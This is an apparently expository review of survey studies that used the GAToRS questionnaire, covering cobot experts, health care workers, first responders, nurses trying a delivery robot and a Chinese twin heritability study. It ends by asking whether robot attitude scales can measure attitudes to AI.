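Most researchers who use GAToRS are studying another question, such as what nurses think of a delivery robot or what information emergency workers need from a robot. They add the 20 items to measure how participants already felt about robots. Their samples tend to be small and to come from one occupation. A study of Chinese twins is the main exception, though it used only the two negative subscales.

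### Robots at work

*Integrating collaborative robots in manufacturing, logistics, and agriculture* reports ratings from 31 experts from nine European countries, who all worked with collaborative robots (cobots) or had worked near them in the previous five years. They rated the items from 1 to 5, with "cobot" in place of "robot". Item averages on S+ ranged from 3.91 to 4.38. On P−, fear of cobots and nervousness around them averaged only 1.39. The paper is inconsistent about the highest P− average, since it gives a range up to 2.27 but names the item about touch, at 1.97, as the highest. Both figures are well below the midpoint of 3.

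Answers on S− varied more from item to item. The experts agreed that robotics needs close monitoring (3.72) and that unregulated use can lead to upheavals (3.37), but disagreed that cobots will take away jobs (2.13) or reduce contact between people (2.16). An average over the whole subscale would be near the midpoint and reflect neither opinion. This split is consistent with S− covering both a demand for oversight and a prediction of harm, but doesn't prove it, because items that belong together can still differ in how easy they are to agree with.

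In their written answers, the experts did mention the loss of low-paid warehouse jobs, and also new jobs in supervision and maintenance. So a rating of 2.13 may mean they expect the gains to make up for the losses.

Italian health care workers were also favourable towards robots. Carradore, Bertuzzi and colleagues (2023) surveyed 302 of them for *Health Care Workers' Attitudes Towards Social Robots*. The Italian translation study had the same number of respondents, so the two papers probably share them. Most had little personal experience of social robots but were very interested in the science behind them. The paper suggests that this interest could help them accept the robots, but it could also have made them more likely to fill in the questionnaire.

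Selection is a bigger problem in the study of emergency workers. For *First Responders' Perceptions of Semantic Information for Situational Awareness*, Ruan, Betta and colleagues (2025) recruited 22 people from eight countries through their professional contacts. The participants, who included firefighters and medical staff, answered in one of four languages on a scale from 1 to 7. Only one, a drone pilot, scored higher on P− than on P+, and three scored higher on S− than on S+. But people whom robotics researchers already know are likely to think well of robots. The S+ items also suit this group unusually well, since they refer to giving robots dangerous tasks, which are part of a first responder's job.

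Samples like these can give some idea of how answers relate to one another, but not of how favourable a profession is towards robots. The Berlin study of nurses is the most useful for this because it included a real robot. Friese and colleagues had 30 current and former care workers, most of them nurses, fill in GAToRS online and later try the robot in a simulated ward. The robot was 175 cm tall, had animated eyes and a mouth on a screen, and delivered messages, small items and drinks. Participants took turns as nurse and patient. Their average scores, out of 7, were 4.6 on P+, 2.2 on P−, 5.6 on S+ and 4.5 on S−.

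After the trial they rated the robot and said how strongly they intended to use it. The GAToRS scores correlated with these answers as follows:

| | Perceived usefulness | Scepticism | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **P+** | .549 | −.317 | .483 |
| **P−** | −.359 | .436 | −.226 |
| **S+** | .187 | .085 | .179 |
| **S−** | −.387 | .479 | −.159 |

The participants answered GAToRS first, so the robot can't have shaped their scores. The P+ results are therefore fairly good evidence that the subscale predicts how people judge a real robot, although people who intend to use a robot may not end up using it.

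S+ predicted nothing, and Friese and colleagues suggest that agreeing that robots benefit society is not enough to make someone ready to use one. A simpler explanation is that S+ is largely about dangerous and routine work, while this robot brought people drinks. The sample is also too small to show that P+ predicts intention better than S+ does. With 30 people, the correlation of .483 for P+ is compatible with a true value from about .15 to .72, and the correlation of .179 for S+ with one from about −.19 to .51.

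The participants were volunteers, and Friese and colleagues acknowledge that people who like technology may have been overrepresented. That would make the average scores too favourable. It could also make the correlations too low, because the answers of like-minded people vary less.

### Unease and worry in Chinese twins

Tan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Born to Fear the Machine?*, gave the P− and S− subscales to 162 pairs of twins from Beijing, aged 25 to 35. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average score was 3.07 for P− (α = .70) and 5.50 for S− (α = .75).

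The Berlin participants also scored much higher on S− than on P−, and Ruan and colleagues found more concern at the societal level too. The gap between the averages may come largely from the wording, so it doesn't necessarily show that people worry more about society than about themselves. The S− statements are easier to accept, since they claim only that robots *may* make us lazier or that unregulated use *can* lead to upheavals, whereas "Robots scare me" is a much stronger claim.

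The correlation between the two subscales depends much less on how easy the items are to accept, and it was only .16. Measurement error lowers any correlation, but the usual correction for it, which uses the two alphas, makes little difference here:

$$\frac{.16}{\sqrt{.70 \times .75}} \approx .22$$

Tan and colleagues also measured affinity toward robots with five statements, such as feeling relaxed with a robot at home. People with more affinity tended to be less uneasy (P−, r = −.20) but slightly more worried (S−, r = +.17). If both subscales measured one general dislike of robots, both correlations should be negative. Averaging P− and S− into one negative score would have hidden this difference, because the two correlations nearly cancel out, leaving about −.02.

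One possible reason people who like robots worry more about them is that they expect robots to spread and so take the consequences more seriously. A tendency to agree with any statement could also produce the positive correlation. But it would push the correlation between affinity and P− upwards too, so it can't explain why that correlation is negative.

Twins resemble each other, so their answers are not independent. Tan and colleagues therefore repeatedly picked one twin at random from each pair and recalculated the correlations. The correlation between P− and S− fell to .03, and their correlations with affinity became −.30 and +.22, respectively. Random picking should on average reproduce the original figures, so it is unclear why they changed this much. Both sets of figures still support treating personal unease and societal worry as separate.

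It is also unclear whether the twins answered all five P− items. The highest P− score was 5.25, which requires four answers, because the average of five whole numbers can only end in .0, .2, .4, .6 or .8. The paper's summary of P− mentions fear, unease at work, nervousness and misunderstood commands but not touch, so the team may have dropped that item. However, its summary of S− also mentions only four concerns, even though the lowest S− score, 2.80, requires five answers. The respondent who scored 5.25 may instead have skipped a question.

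### Are these attitudes heritable?

Tan and colleagues' main question was whether genes contribute to differences in these attitudes. Their sample had 98 identical and 64 fraternal pairs. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, any extra similarity between identical twins comes from the other half of the genetic effect. Doubling it gives a rough estimate of heritability, the share of the differences between people that genes account for:

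$$h^2 \approx 2(r_{MZ} - r_{DZ})$$

Here $r_{MZ}$ is the correlation between identical twins and $r_{DZ}$ the correlation between fraternal ones.

The paper reports correlations of .42 and .30 for P−, and .49 and .24 for S−. These appear to be reliabilities for the average of a pair, which are higher than ordinary twin correlations. Converted to ordinary correlations, they are about .27 and .18 for P−, and .32 and .14 for S−, which fit the study's own models much better. The formula then gives roughly .2 for P− and .4 for S−.

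The models divide the differences between people into three parts: genes, surroundings that twins share, and everything else, including measurement error. For P−, the full model attributed 16% of the differences to genes (95% interval 0 to 43%) and 10% to shared surroundings (0 to 37%). Tan and colleagues then removed shared surroundings because the model fit about as well without them. This assigned all the similarity between twins to genes and raised the genetic estimate to 27% (10 to 43%). For S−, the estimate was 32% (15 to 47%).

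But models that included shared surroundings and left out genes fit almost as well. For P−, the BIC, where lower means a better fit, was −720.90 with genes and −720.75 without. For S−, it was −726.80 with genes and −725.58 without. Researchers usually treat differences below 2 as negligible. The study therefore shows that twins resemble each other in these attitudes, but not whether genes or upbringing cause the resemblance.

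A direct comparison of the two kinds of twins has a reported p-value of .006 for S−, which seems like stronger evidence, but that figure matches a calculation that counts each of the 324 people as a separate pair. Counting the 162 pairs instead gives a p-value of about .04, and also using the converted correlations raises it to about .11, which is not significant at the usual .05 level.

Tan and colleagues also link P− to victim sensitivity, a tendency to react strongly to being treated unfairly, and attribute about 74% of this link to shared genes. But the correlation is only .15, so victim sensitivity accounts for about 2% of the variation in P−. Its correlation with S− was almost the same, at .13. Tan and colleagues concede that the genetic effects might reflect general negativity rather than anything specific to machines.

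### Can a robot scale measure attitudes to AI?

Tan and colleagues describe their twin study as being about attitudes to "AI agents". Before answering, participants read a definition that covered both robots and virtual agents such as voice assistants, and saw pictures of each. The GAToRS statements were still about robots, which Tan and colleagues name as a limitation. *Tool, Threat, Tutor, Talk, and Trend*, a study of college students' attitudes to ChatGPT, also reviews GAToRS as a measure of attitudes to AI, under the heading of chatbots and AI.

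Sixteen of the 20 items would make sense with "AI" in place of "robot". The four exceptions are the P− items about being touched by a robot and being near one, and the two S+ items about dangerous work, which usually requires a machine that is physically present.

An item about robots can also make sense for AI but measure a different attitude. A translator may fear losing their job to AI but not to robots, while a warehouse worker may fear the reverse. People may also want strict regulation for different reasons, such as preventing hand injuries from industrial robots or surveillance using AI.

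Questionnaires written for AI cover some of what GAToRS leaves out. The 20-item General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS), which Astrid Schepman and Paul Rodway published in 2020, includes the statement that AI is used to spy on people. It gives a positive and a negative score. Schepman and Rodway also found that people favoured AI for work with large amounts of data, such as astronomy, but not for tasks that call for human judgment, such as psychological counselling. A general score for robots or AI would hide this difference.

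The GAAIS does not separate personal from societal attitudes, although the twin results suggest this is worth doing. It may overlap with P+, which is partly about trust. In *Validation of the general attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, Sacco, Manzi and colleagues (2025) gave the GAAIS to two groups of Italian adults, 205 and 121 people. Those who tended to distrust what others told them were more sceptical of AI, and those who readily believed others were more forgiving of its drawbacks.

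The best source for a measured link between attitudes to AI and to robots is a Polish study, *Measurement of General Attitude Toward AI and its Relationship with AI Anxiety* (2026). Juranek and Pochwatko translated the ATTARI-12, a 12-item scale that gives one score for attitude to AI, and gave it to 332 people along with the Polish NARS. A favourable attitude to AI correlated −.72 with a negative attitude to interacting with robots and −.56 with a negative attitude to robots with human traits. The ATTARI-12 correlated more strongly, at .85, with another scale of attitudes to AI. They conclude that AI scales can serve as moderate proxies for views of robots.

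The data quality was poor. On one recruitment platform, 42% of respondents failed an attention check, and people took less than seven minutes on average to answer more than 50 items. The researchers removed those who failed, but other careless respondents probably remained. These respondents are more likely to have weakened the correlation of −.72 than to have created it, because half the ATTARI-12 items are negative and reverse-scored. Someone who gives the same answer throughout therefore ends up in the middle of the scale, whatever their NARS score.

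These correlations concern the NARS, and the twin study gives reason to doubt that they hold for GAToRS. Tan and colleagues also measured fear of losing control over AI, using a subscale of the AI Anxiety Scale. Scores on this subscale correlated only .03 with P− and .04 with S−. In Poland, the same subscale correlated .60 with a negative attitude to interacting with robots.

The two studies differ in language and in participants' ages, which ranged from 18 to 78 in Poland, but these differences seem unlikely to explain such a large gap. The robot questionnaires may measure different things. Fear of losing control is also only one attitude to AI. Anxiety about losing jobs to AI would be a fairer comparison for S−, but Tan and colleagues calculated correlations only for traits that appeared heritable, and job anxiety wasn't one of them. Still, their results are more relevant to GAToRS, and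 they are evidence against using its scores as a substitute for attitudes to AI. They also don't support the idea that S− is closer to those attitudes than P− is.

Laakasuo's group has since studied how people judge particular decisions by AI. *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (2025), by Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, reports eight experiments with 5,837 participants. In the first, people read about a man who had been in a coma for five years and used six items to rate whether a human or robot doctor's decision was right. They approved less of the robot's decision than the human's when the doctor turned off life support, but not when the doctor kept the patient alive. A general dislike of robots or AI would have lowered approval of both decisions.
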